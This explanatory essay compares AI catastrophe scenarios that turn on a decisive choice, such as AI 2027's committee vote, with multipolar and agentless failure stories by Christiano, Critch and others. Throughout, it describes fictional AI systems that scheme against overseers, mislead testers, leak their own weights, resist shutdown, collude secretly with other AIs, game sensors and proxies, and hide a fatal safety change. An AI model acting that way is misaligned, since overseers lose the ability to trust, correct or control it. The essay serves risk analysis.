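# AI Catastrophe Without a Decisive Choice: Multipolar and Agentless Failure Stories Compared with Decision-Centred Scenarios

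## What separates a story about decisions from a story about processes

AI catastrophe scenarios describe, usually with fictional details, how the development of artificial intelligence could end in human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Researchers and forecasters write them to make a broad worry concrete enough to argue about. The scenarios differ widely in what causes the catastrophe. In a decision-centred scenario, the outcome depends on an identifiable choice by one person or a small group. In an agentless story, many people, organisations or AI systems take part, but no single one is the main cause.

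*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company whose most capable AI system shows signs of scheming against it. A committee of officials and executives votes six to four to keep using the system, and in that ending humanity dies out. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which companies hand their management to software because the ones that hesitate fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other and eventually exhaust the land, water and air that people need to live.

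The two kinds of story differ in what would have had to change to prevent the outcome. In the committee's case, changing two votes would have been enough. Critch's economy has no comparable moment, because if any one company were removed, a competitor would do the same work. Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and it ends the same way. The pressure to automate would have to change, and no participant sets that alone.

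### Basic terms

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. In *AI 2027*, it results from ordinary training, which mostly rewards the system for succeeding at tasks. Outside a narrow range of checkable claims, the training process cannot distinguish honest statements from those that only look honest. The system ends up with whatever goals scored best in training, and it treats the company's written rules as constraints, much as an ambitious chief executive treats regulation.

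An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its user or developer wants. Such a system can still misunderstand what they want, or faithfully serve a user whose aims harm everyone else. Writers differ on how much intent alignment would help prevent agentless failures. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) describes the problems he considers most important if researchers fail to achieve it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if each system did what its designers intended. They also use "alignment" more broadly, to cover how well whole economies and governments satisfy what people want, so readers have to check which sense an author is using.

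In a takeover, AI systems seize control from the people who held it. Some authors also require this to be sudden, including Chin (2025), who uses "AI takeover" as another name for sudden loss of control in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. Christiano's story shows why it helps to leave speed out of the definition. In it, military leaders keep their nominal authority while control slips away without a battle. They discover the loss when they issue an order and the automated institutions beneath them ignore it.

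Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *AI 2027* it lasts about nine months, from a system that matches the best human programmers in March 2027 to one that far exceeds the best humans at every cognitive task in December. The forecasters thought a pace up to five times slower or faster was plausible. Takeoff speed is separate from the starting date, since a fast takeoff could as easily begin in 2035.

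A multipolar world has several comparably powerful actors, and a unipolar world has one dominant actor. The actors may be states, companies or AI systems.

### Number, speed and choice

The number of powerful actors, the speed of events and whether anyone's choice settles the outcome can vary separately, although people often picture two combinations: a single AI with a sudden crisis and a fateful decision, or many AIs with a slow decline and nobody in charge. Critch crosses the number of powerful actors (polarity) with takeoff speed in a table, and warns readers against fixating on speed. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) offers a useful test for the role of choice: whether the level of risk would fall if one agent behaved differently and the rest of the situation stayed the same.

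A multipolar story can pass that test easily. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a variant of *AI 2027* whose writer worked with the same team, two American companies trail the leader by only a month and a Chinese company is more than six months behind. The outcome still depends heavily on what a few people do. The American president orders the shutdown of the leading company's misaligned system, then forces the sale of most of that company's computing power to a safer rival. When Iranian drones hit a data centre, the United States retaliates but avoids a wider war, which would have given the hostile AIs the chaos they need for a takeover. A treaty follows. The AIs make choices too. The misaligned system has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, so the shutdown order does not eliminate it, and the AIs privately negotiate a division of outer space that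 leaves humanity with a quarter.

A multipolar world with a deliberate decision can also move slowly. A plan that Axios reported in *First look* (2026) calls for a verified slowdown between the United States and China, with companies in several countries advancing towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Although the plan is meant to avoid catastrophe, it has the same causal structure as a decision-centred scenario, because the outcome depends on whether governments agree.

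Critch's "flash war" is agentless and very fast. Two countries each build AI to watch the other's weapons, and each commits to all-out retaliation if its system detects an attack. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. In one version machines fire automatically, and in another human teams receive the false warning and follow their instructions. Critch attributes both versions to the policy of deterring threats with threats, which turns a technical fault into a war.

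The version with humans is harder to call agentless, because a team that disobeyed would have prevented that particular war. But the danger of another false alarm a year later would have remained, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test concerns the level of risk. So whether it counts as agentless can depend on whether one is explaining a single event or a continuing danger.

Critch also describes a faster version of the economic story. A company releases software that lets organisations without human managers make deals on their own. Dozens of these organisations exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. In the second year, some of them begin covering the Earth with factories that build factories. These events take about as long as the takeoff in *AI 2027*, but they don't include a vote like the one in that scenario.

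A slow build-up can end abruptly, so "speed" can refer to either the build-up or the collapse. Chin's example is the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered in under half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion in value. The shift to automated high-frequency trading that made the crash possible had taken years. In the second half of his essay, Christiano describes society growing dependent on AI over a long period before a local shock sets off a cascade of failures. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses the term "accumulative risk" for the same pattern, in which many lesser harms wear down society's resilience until a shock causes collapse.

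| Story | Powerful actors | Speed | Does a choice settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | One leader, with a rival two months behind | Fast | Yes, a committee vote |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* | Three American companies and one Chinese | Fast | Largely, through several choices |
| Slowdown plan reported by Axios | Companies in several countries | Slow | Yes, an international deal |
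| Christiano, part I: goals that are easy to measure | Many | Slow | No |
| Christiano, part II: influence-seeking systems | Many | Slow build-up, sudden end | No |
| Critch, production web | Many companies | Slow, with one fast version | No |
| Critch, flash war | Two countries | Very fast | Disputable when humans are in the loop |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Many | Slow | No |
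| Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) | Many | Slow build-up, sudden end | No |

*AI 2027* is only roughly unipolar. Its leading company has a fifth of the world's AI computing power, the leading Chinese company has a tenth, and fear of losing the race influences everyone who has to decide. The table also has no unipolar story without a decisive choice, though one is easy to construct, because a single organisation can also drift into catastrophe. Christiano remarks that with a fast enough takeoff, the problems he describes would stay basically the same but play out within a single AI laboratory.

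### Where the agentless stories come from

Several of these stories have roots in two essays by the blogger Scott Alexander, who later rewrote the text of *AI 2027* in a livelier style. "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) takes the figure of Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, which uses the ancient god of child sacrifice as a symbol of what is inhuman in modern civilisation. Critch highlights the essay's central question: "if everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it?" Alexander imagines a country with two rules: everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anybody who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate this arrangement, but each obeys because the others would otherwise kill them, so it can continue without a tyrant.

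The general mechanism is competition. People competing for something, such as market share, get a chance to gain a little more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance pull ahead, and the others copy them or drop out. In the end, everyone is in roughly the same position relative to their rivals as before, but without the thing they gave up. In Alexander's example, some rats on an island stop making art to spend more time finding food, and after enough generations no rat makes art.

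Real societies have not sunk that far, and Alexander gives four reasons: spare resources, physical limits on how hard anyone can push, markets and elections that partly reward giving people what they want, and coordination through laws and norms. He expects technology to erode most of these protections. For example, a plantation that can buy picking robots no longer has to offer conditions that workers will accept. He proposes a unipolar solution, in which a single superintelligence shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition for good. He concedes that central control replaces the risk of these traps with the risk of tyranny.

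*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, disputes the premise that people are wholly selfish. It suggests that much of the pessimism disappears if people are only 95 per cent selfish. Science gives this objection some support. Alexander lists it among his traps because a lone researcher gains little by adopting stricter statistics, but scientists have cooperated to challenge poor methods and raise standards. Competition therefore leaves more room for cooperation than the rat island suggests. The example doesn't show whether it would leave enough room among automated companies, which might not have even that 5 per cent of unselfishness.

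In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander (2016) applies the idea to business. A company makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with management software, and each step raises profit. Then an automated fund buys the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry materials for other automated companies. If this happens everywhere, the economy can grow enormously while serving nobody. In the smallest version, one company makes mining robots from steel and sells them to another, which uses them to produce more steel, and the two can trade forever.

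Alexander then raises objections to his own scenario. The first companies had to sell to humans, and later ones had to sell to those companies, so a loop without people should form only by accident. Humans should also remain the shareholders of last resort. He worries more about drift. If each of a hundred layers of companies serves the layer below it slightly wrongly, the last may be far from anything a person wants. He does not expect this future, because he thinks superintelligence would emerge in a laboratory before an economy could grow up around it. The ascended economy, as he conceived it, therefore depends on a slow takeoff. Critch, who cites the essay as a forerunner, drops that condition in his faster version and puts more emphasis on how little it matters who performs each step.

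Writing from a policy perspective in 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to the usual division of AI dangers into misuse, where a person uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, and they added structural risk, which comes from the situation actors are in, such as a race. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. They also cite a contested account of the First World War in which interlocking railway timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation, even though the trains worked as intended.

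AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. If it made hidden missiles and submarines easy to track, a state that feared losing its ability to strike back would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, and any resulting war might involve no AI weapons. Existing pressures can also make AI more dangerous. Investigators found that the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that function off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

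The Uber case supports the structural view less clearly than the railway case does, because engineers chose to switch off the brake, though incentives explain why. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, warns that a separate category of structural risks would have vague boundaries. Most disasters have both structural and other causes. In a discussion of the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah also observed that "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people readily call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

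Chin replaces such categories with seven dimensions that can vary independently for any risk. Three of them matter most here. Intent is whether the harm is deliberate. Polarity, in Chin's usage, is whether the harm comes from a single agent or from interactions among several, not how many great powers there are. Linearity is whether the harm follows a step-by-step chain of causes or arises from feedback loops and cascades, where small failures combine into a large one. Chin rates sudden loss of control as single-agent and linear, with variable intent, and gradual loss of control as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear.

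Those ratings fit the familiar examples, but they group the features into the same two packages again, and the names of the risks already include speed. The flash war, however, is sudden, multi-agent and non-linear. The scheme can accommodate such a case, since Chin describes the dimensions as subjective and the list of risks as incomplete. But it has no dimension for whether a different choice by one person would have changed the ending.

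## How a decision-centred scenario works: AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, humanity's future depends on a vote by ten people. Most of the plot before the vote explains how they came to hold that power.

### How the plot narrows to a vote

AI 2027 calls the leading company OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain uses its AI systems mainly to speed up its own AI research, so that each model helps to build the next, and it keeps the best models in-house. In January 2027 only about 200 of its researchers and 50 government officials are supposed to know what the newest model can do, although Chinese spies also know. Employees who sympathise with AI safety are later sidelined or removed through security vetting, for fear that they will leak information.

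Other possible checks also fail. Congress and the courts are too slow and know too little. OpenBrain's American competitors call for rules to slow it down, but it already has the President's support. The Chinese government wants an arms control treaty, but its overtures to American diplomats produce no agreement.

China nonetheless stays in the race. In February its spies and hackers steal the model Agent-2 for DeepCent, a fictional company at the centre of a nationalised Chinese effort. DeepCent has less computing power and will probably fall further behind, but in late summer the gap is still only two months. Because the gap is so small, anyone who proposes a pause has to explain why it would not give China the lead.

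In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human thinking speed and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its staff can barely follow the work. They have put Agent-4 in charge of cybersecurity, and the company cannot easily do without it by the time anyone suspects it. Agent-4 is deceiving its overseers about its goals and intends to make its successor loyal to Agent-4.

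Researchers notice warning signs, but none is conclusive. Tools for detecting deceptive thinking raise alarms, but they are prone to false positives. Other experiments show that current methods would not reliably expose or correct a scheming model, but they do not prove that Agent-4 is scheming. The most concerned researchers set out their case in an internal memo. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4, bring back the previous model and have it design a more transparent system, even if the result is less capable. The company's leaders are interested but reluctant because DeepCent is so close behind.

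The plot depends on this uncertainty, because the vote would hardly be close if there were proof of deception, and nobody would call a vote without any evidence of it. In a footnote, AI 2027 says it is very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Members of Congress issue subpoenas, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House, already nervous about the pace of events, also fears that a private company is becoming too powerful. It expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. It considers replacing the chief executive too, but drops the idea when employees protest.

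The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on a model that may be misaligned, and that trusting it further carries a serious risk of AI takeover. Their less worried colleagues answer that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is two months behind. The United States could slow down and keep its lead only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

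The large forces in the story affect the outcome through this discussion, where the race with China is a reason to continue and public anger is a reason to stop. Neither compels a member's vote, since in each ending four of the ten members hear the same arguments as the majority and vote the other way.

### What the vote changes

In the race ending, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4. The company applies some quick fixes, the warning signs go away, and its leaders persuade themselves they have dealt with the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans, and it makes sure the committee sees reasons to trust it and no reasons to stop.

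China's leader, now frightened of both American power and misaligned AI, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why America should stop while it is winning, and the race continues. Agent-5 spreads through the government, the economy and the armed forces. American and Chinese AIs encourage an arms race and then propose a peace treaty, under which a successor they design together will replace them both. The successor secretly serves the AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills humanity with biological weapons.

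According to the narration, December 2027, about two months after the vote, was probably the last month when people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The President refused to negotiate between the vote and then, so even in this ending the committee did not have the last chance to avert disaster.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four the other way but does not shut Agent-4 down immediately. The company first locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies used to communicate, so they have to message each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, increasing its alignment expertise fivefold. They question isolated copies of Agent-4, the copies contradict each other, and the company's leaders then have enough evidence to shut the system down.

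Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It is still misaligned, but its overseers would notice any substantial plotting. It is also much less useful than Agent-4, speeding up AI research by a factor of 20 rather than 70.

As opponents of the slowdown predicted, OpenBrain loses its lead. By December, DeepCent's models are about as capable as its own. A second decision restores the American position. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain then has half of the world total. Hundreds more researchers join the project, and by January 2028 OpenBrain has built Safer-2, which is aligned.

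Then the race resumes. When the superintelligent Safer-4 arrives in April, some people beg for more time to check it, but the company continues because DeepCent is close behind. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, but DeepCent's misaligned model betrays the Chinese government in exchange for a share of outer space. By about 2030, most of the world has joined a federation under American control.

So the vote gives the researchers time to investigate, but the good ending also depends on several other things. The researchers must find proof, the other companies must give up their computers without a fight, and a reliable alignment method must emerge within about three months. The people who end up controlling the AIs must also not misuse them. Some members of the enlarged committee fantasise about taking over the world, and an appendix leaves open whether the committee eventually gives up its power.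 In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the default result of successful alignment as "technofeudalism", in which a few dozen technology magnates and officials hold power but are too divided to be crushingly dictatorial.

### How the team built the branch

Up to the vote, the two endings share the same model with the same hidden goals, and the same evidence, rival and arguments. Nothing earlier in the plot explains why the members vote differently. The slowdown vote is attributed to public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment, but both exist in the race ending too. AI 2027 sets the vote each way and works out what might follow.

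The writers produced the two endings by different methods, so the comparison is not the one-variable experiment it resembles. They wrote the race ending first, repeatedly asking what would happen next without aiming for a particular result, and they scrapped the draft and started again many times. Afterwards they added a more hopeful branch. They chose its kind of outcome in advance, with humans still in control, and asked what would most likely lead there from the same branch point. Only the race ending is therefore a forecast, and the matching vote counts do not mean that the writers considered the endings equally likely.

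*AI 2027* also states, in two appendices, that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. Its writers think slowing down was the better choice, but they don't endorse many of the other actions in either branch. They consider the ending's assumptions about technical alignment optimistic and describe it as a best guess at how humanity might muddle through with the help of luck, rude awakenings and virtuous people winning power struggles. They promised quite different recommendations, which the team later set out in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

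The scenario also drew on more than a dozen war games with hundreds of participants, according to the *About Us* page of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind it. The team has now run over 30. A game lasts four hours and suits 8 to 14 players. It starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. The team starts there because it considers this the last point in the scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. Most games end with superintelligence, but by very different routes. The AI follows human intentions in some games and is misaligned in others. Governments may cede power to the leading company without noticing, and a few games escalate to a third world war.

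Every game starts from the same position, so the spread of results gives some support to the idea that choices made after April 2027 could matter a great deal. But a dozen people decide what happens in a war game, so the result will usually seem to depend on their choices. Slow pressures that work through millions of customers and employees are harder to represent in a game that lasts an afternoon.

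The decision falls to a few people largely because events move so fast. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander concludes that at this speed there will be no time for a grassroots campaign or even legislation, so safety will depend on how much a company's leaders care about it, how skilled the alignment team is and how willing the other employees are to rebel. The plot gives outsiders slightly more influence, but only through insiders. The newspaper story helps to bring about the committee, and public pressure contributes to the vote for a slowdown.

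The conclusion depends on a pace that the team considered faster than average. Astral Codex Ten explained at publication that Kokotajlo's median estimate for the explosive phase of AI progress had already moved from 2027 to 2028, though 2027 remained his single most likely year, and that other team members expected that phase later. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. With a few more years, legislators and voters would have more chance to affect the outcome, and the committee might matter less.

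Alexander also points to another pivotal decision. In March 2027 OpenBrain lets its models think in "neuralese", a stream of numbers that carries more information than English but that people cannot read. This makes the models more capable and their scheming much harder to detect. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that he hopes real researchers considering this step will remember it as the decision that doomed humanity in *AI 2027*. Both endings include the step because it comes before the branch point, but the slowdown ending reverses it. Much of the effect of the committee's vote is to undo this engineering choice, which the plot covers in a few lines.

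### Could Agent-4 have prevented its own shutdown?

The branch assumes that people can carry out whatever they decide. In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 has superhuman hacking ability and guards the company's network, yet it lets the humans cut its copies off from each other and then shut it down. One reader asked why Agent-4 would not act first, since it would probably see the investigation coming and could prepare an escape, let a competitor steal a copy, or help the committee members who wanted to continue.

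*AI 2027* explains why Agent-4 does not try to escape before anyone suspects it. The company will let Agent-4 design the next model as long as it seems trustworthy, and Agent-4 would lose that chance if anyone noticed an escape attempt. This reason for staying is much weaker once a memo accusing Agent-4 is circulating.

One of the writers replied that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but not good enough at corporate politics to get the outcome it wanted. The committee might also decide out of Agent-4's sight and act before it could react, and an early escape would be very risky. If Agent-4 could manipulate the committee, the result would resemble the race ending, so the objection might only make the slowdown ending less likely. The reader answered that locking the shared memory would take planning and testing, which would be hard to hide from the system in charge of security, and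 that doing nothing was also risky for Agent-4. The writer agreed that the suggested strategies were plausible, though perhaps not low-risk, and said no player had tried them in the war games.

Kokotajlo later went further in comments published with *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*. He calls it a flaw in the slowdown ending that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", and says the AI would realistically find some way to resist.

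This concession weakens the vote as a turning point. If Agent-4 can defeat a shutdown, the committee is choosing between a takeover and a struggle it might lose. The most important choices would then have come earlier, when OpenBrain gave the model control of the company's security or adopted a form of reasoning that nobody could read. The story would still depend on decisions, but the people who made them would not have known how much was at stake.

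### Three close rivals

Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, published in January 2026, builds on this objection. Its two main changes to *AI 2027* are that Agent-4 fights back and that OpenBrain has close American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. Veld also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, that the American government reacts somewhat more competently and that AI persuasion plays a larger part. Because so much changes at once, comparing the two scenarios can't isolate the effect of the extra companies, but it does show where the important choices might lie when no single company is in charge.

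Some decisions go to executives. The heads of NeuroMorph and Elaris, worried about OpenBrain's growing lead, have already discussed a merger in private, and the leaked memo persuades them to go ahead. They adopt Elaris's model, Elara-3, which gives the government a capable alternative to Agent-4. The committee in *AI 2027* could only fall back on an older OpenBrain model.

The President then orders the two models to test each other. Elara-3, which is aligned, correctly concludes that Agent-4 is not, but Agent-4 misleads the human experts and casts suspicion on Elara-3. The official assessment is only that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. Much like the committee, the White House has to weigh weak evidence of misalignment against the fear of losing to China, and the President orders the shutdown.

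In the slowdown ending, a similar decision started a recovery. Here it fails to contain Agent-4, because a stolen copy is already working with DeepCent's model, which is also misaligned. China's leaders do not trust the American test results, but they worry about sabotage and freeze their copy too. Before they finish, Agent-4 has sent more copies of itself to computers around the world, so the danger remains even though both governments independently chose caution.

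The President's next decision may matter more. China has pulled ahead, and the U.S. government wants to combine the American companies' computing power. It could merge OpenBrain into Elaris or Elaris into OpenBrain. Continued testing makes Elara-3 look more trustworthy and raises doubts about OpenBrain's older model, Agent-3. The President chooses Elaris, which devotes a fifth of its computing power to alignment and control. The opposite choice would have put most of the American companies' computing power behind the company whose models looked least trustworthy.

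Agent-4 responds by publishing its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that any government with enough computing power can run it. It tells leaders in several dozen countries that the Americans shut it down because it would not serve their bid for domination. The United States threatens sanctions against any country that hosts Agent-4 and offers computing power and advanced AI to those that accept American oversight. More than a dozen countries refuse. The decisions are still identifiable, but each one now has less effect on the outcome, because no single government can end the threat by refusing to host Agent-4 while others are running it.

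The AIs make the final bargain themselves. Agent-4 and DeepCent's model would like to take over, but they expect the United States to overtake them, and Elara-3 would rather give up part of space than risk a war. None of them can trust the others to keep a promise once the balance of power changes, so they design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both a public arms control treaty and a secret division of the universe. Elara-3 tells the White House about the secret part, while the other governments see only the treaty. Human leaders still have to approve the arrangement, but their alternative to the terms the AIs drafted is a war they might lose.

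Veld identifies three main effects of a close race between several companies. Each company is more reluctant to slow down, which raises the risk. The companies also compete for customers and investment, so they release powerful models earlier, which alerts the public and the government to what AI can do. Finally, a wider variety of advanced models makes it more likely that at least one is aligned and that at least one is not. The story relies mostly on the second and third effects. Veld played down the first because OpenBrain already spends only 3 per cent of its computing power on alignment in *AI 2027*, which leaves little for extra competition to cut. The relatively hopeful result therefore depends on that starting point and on Veld's optimism about alignment, which he says is greater than the rest of the team's.

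It also depends on where he chose to branch. If the bargain collapsed, the misaligned AIs would attempt a takeover and a world war would follow. Veld considers both outcomes plausible and hard to rank, and he wrote the version in which the bargain holds largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo finds the sequence a little too fast and too optimistic, but takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the war games. Veld was surprised by how closely his conclusion resembled the slowdown ending. He tried two alternatives, but both ran into problems, and he does not know whether the resemblance reflects reality or a lack of imagination.

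One episode in Veld's scenario fits the decision-centred pattern less well. In the spring of 2027, executives at all three American companies argue about whether to release their latest models. Some want more time to fix faults, but others fear losing revenue and investment to whoever launches first, and they win the argument. A hospital network then asks NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medicine. Training had rewarded the model for making code run fast, so it removes a safety check that is rarely used. It knows that an overdose is possible but does not tell the engineers, and four patients die. NeuroMorph's executives could have held their model back, but two competitors faced the same pressure to release, and any model rewarded for speed might have made the same change.

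## Losing control by optimising what can be measured

The hospital deaths in Veld's scenario happened because training rewarded the speed of code, which is easy to measure, and neglected safety in rare cases. In the first part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes the same kind of error spreading through a whole society.

### Measures that stand in for goals

In Christiano's example, someone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error can't be relied on to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of task, because it can test huge numbers of strategies against a measured result.

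People try to close the gap with proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. A police force can count complaints and ask residents how safe they feel. A company can treat profit as a sign that customers value its products. These proxies work tolerably at first, but Christiano expects them to stop tracking the underlying goals under powerful optimisation. In his scenario, automated policing eventually improves its figures by hiding its failures and coercing people who complain, and companies turn to manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who want to do some good with their profits are surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they are succeeding.

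All these abuses have human precedents, which makes the decline hard to recognise. People do get richer for a while, and well-informed observers can reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes are worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Populist movements sense that something is wrong but push for the wrong changes. Any state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong.

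One reader of the essay expected people to solve this problem without special effort, because they could use AI to improve their own reasoning. The disagreement is partly about whether AI can improve judgement as quickly as it improves persuasion. Good judgement is hard to measure, which supports Christiano's view, but people who notice that they are losing control have a strong reason to seek better help.

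### What harder optimisation does to a bad measure

A flawed proxy is not enough to produce this outcome, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate policies (rules for how an AI system acts) and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the policy's true value plus an independent error. Value and error both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

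The highest of 1,000 draws from that curve averages about 3.24. Each score is the sum of two independent draws, one for true value and one for error, which multiplies the spread by √2, or about 1.41, so the winning score averages about 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of any score is true value. The winner is therefore worth about 2.3 on average, compared with 0 for a policy chosen at random. Searching a million policies raises the winning score to about 6.9 and its true value to about 3.4, so the developer still gains from searching harder, even though the score overstates the true value by more.

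This changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x². The largest of 1,000 errors is then typically about 38, while the largest true value is still only about 3.2. The developer nearly always selects the policy with the largest error, and the selected policy's true value averages only about 0.08. The developer would have done better to compare only two policies, which yields an average of about 0.4. Even so, the selected policy is no worse on average than one picked at random, because the errors are independent of true value.

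The search does real damage only if policies gain score at the goal's expense. Suppose the errors again follow a bell curve, but with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with true value. When a policy's true value is higher by 1, its error is now lower by 1.5 on average, so its score is lower by 0.5. The variance of the scores is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, as in the original case, so the best of 1,000 policies again scores about 4.6, but its true value is about −1.1.

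| Type of error | Score, best of 1,000 | True value | Score, best of a million | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of value, bell curve | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Independent of value, heavy-tailed | typically 38 | 0.08 | typically 1,200 | 0.003 |
| Gained at the goal's expense | 4.6 | −1.1 | 6.9 | −1.7 |

The top and bottom rows have identical scores, so a developer who sees only the scores can't tell whether the search is helping or harming. Christiano's police belong in the bottom row, because coercing people who complain improves the figures and makes the city worse. A real proxy might also move from the top row to the bottom one. While honest improvements are easy to find, a better score would mostly reflect better work, but once the search had used them up, higher scores would come mostly from gaming. That would fit Christiano's claim that people get richer for a while.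 The calculation can't establish that this would happen, because it depends on how easily the search finds ways to cheat and whether people can block them.

### Repairing the measure

When people in Christiano's essay notice a proxy failing, they improve it or ban particular abuses, and at first this works. Later the systems become too complex for people to design repairs by reasoning, so the repairs also come from trial and error. In practice, people judge these repairs by whether the measured problems decline, and a repair that hides a problem can pass that test as easily as one that solves it.

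In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano supposes that society handles AI more competently than he expects, but that alignment is also somewhat harder. "Outer" refers to the objective that developers train for. The machines in this story pursue a natural extension of that objective, making things look good to well-informed people, and have no separate goal to hide.

The early failures are embarrassing but fixable. A financial AI puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the automated auditors that value its output. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city if the drones can corrupt the messages coming out of it. Developers respond sensibly by penalising systems when a fraud comes to light later, auditing the auditors and adding so many cameras that tampering with one would show up on another. The systems learn to avoid anything that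 people would eventually recognise as a problem.

For a time, cities are safe, and people are healthier and happier in every way they can measure. But automated factories mostly make components for other automated factories, and machines build the sensors too. People can't tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI system. They train sceptical auditors to look for trouble, but the auditors always report a danger they can't demonstrate in terms a human would understand, so people stop listening.

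Eventually the detection system fails, and no report shows the failure. Machines disable sensors, seize data centres and replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever". They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The extra sensors had removed the reward for small deceptions, but a deception that controlled every sensor at once would still earn a perfect score.

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk from 2023, Christiano explains how correcting an AI system could lead to a loss of control. If a system disables a server and a person gives it a low reward, training may teach it to behave, or to prevent anyone from giving it a low reward. Either behaviour would avoid the penalty, and Christiano does not know which one training would teach.

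He also suggests variations on the 2021 story, in which about three years pass between a slightly strange world and runaway technological change. He guessed that the real figure would be between 3 and 30 years, and a slower pace would make the story much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. He also doubts that a real society would be as competent as the one in the story. In a messier version, AI systems commit widespread fraud and theft until the institutions that should correct them break down.

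### Systems that seek influence

The second part of the 2019 essay adds systems with aims of their own. Training tries a huge number of policies and keeps the ones that perform well. Some of these may seek influence, a term Christiano uses broadly enough to include control of armies. A system that seeks influence and understands its situation has reason to perform well in training, because developers deploy the systems that do. It can therefore score as well as a system that aims only to do the job.

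Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. Influence-seekers might be common among policies that perform well, because many different goals would make influence useful, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes successful policies gradually, and a system might learn to do roughly what its developers want before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to be useful. Christiano finds this only partly reassuring, because slightly more influence-seeking could later raise the score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal. His argument makes influence-seeking plausible, but the number of goals that would lead to it does not show how likely training is to reach any of them.

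Once influence-seekers exist, testing for good behaviour favours those that are best at appearing well behaved. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* is an example. Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seekers to an immune system, which works only while it is more sophisticated than they are. If the influence-seekers are more sophisticated than people, people have to automate the suppression, and the automated systems may then start to seek influence too.

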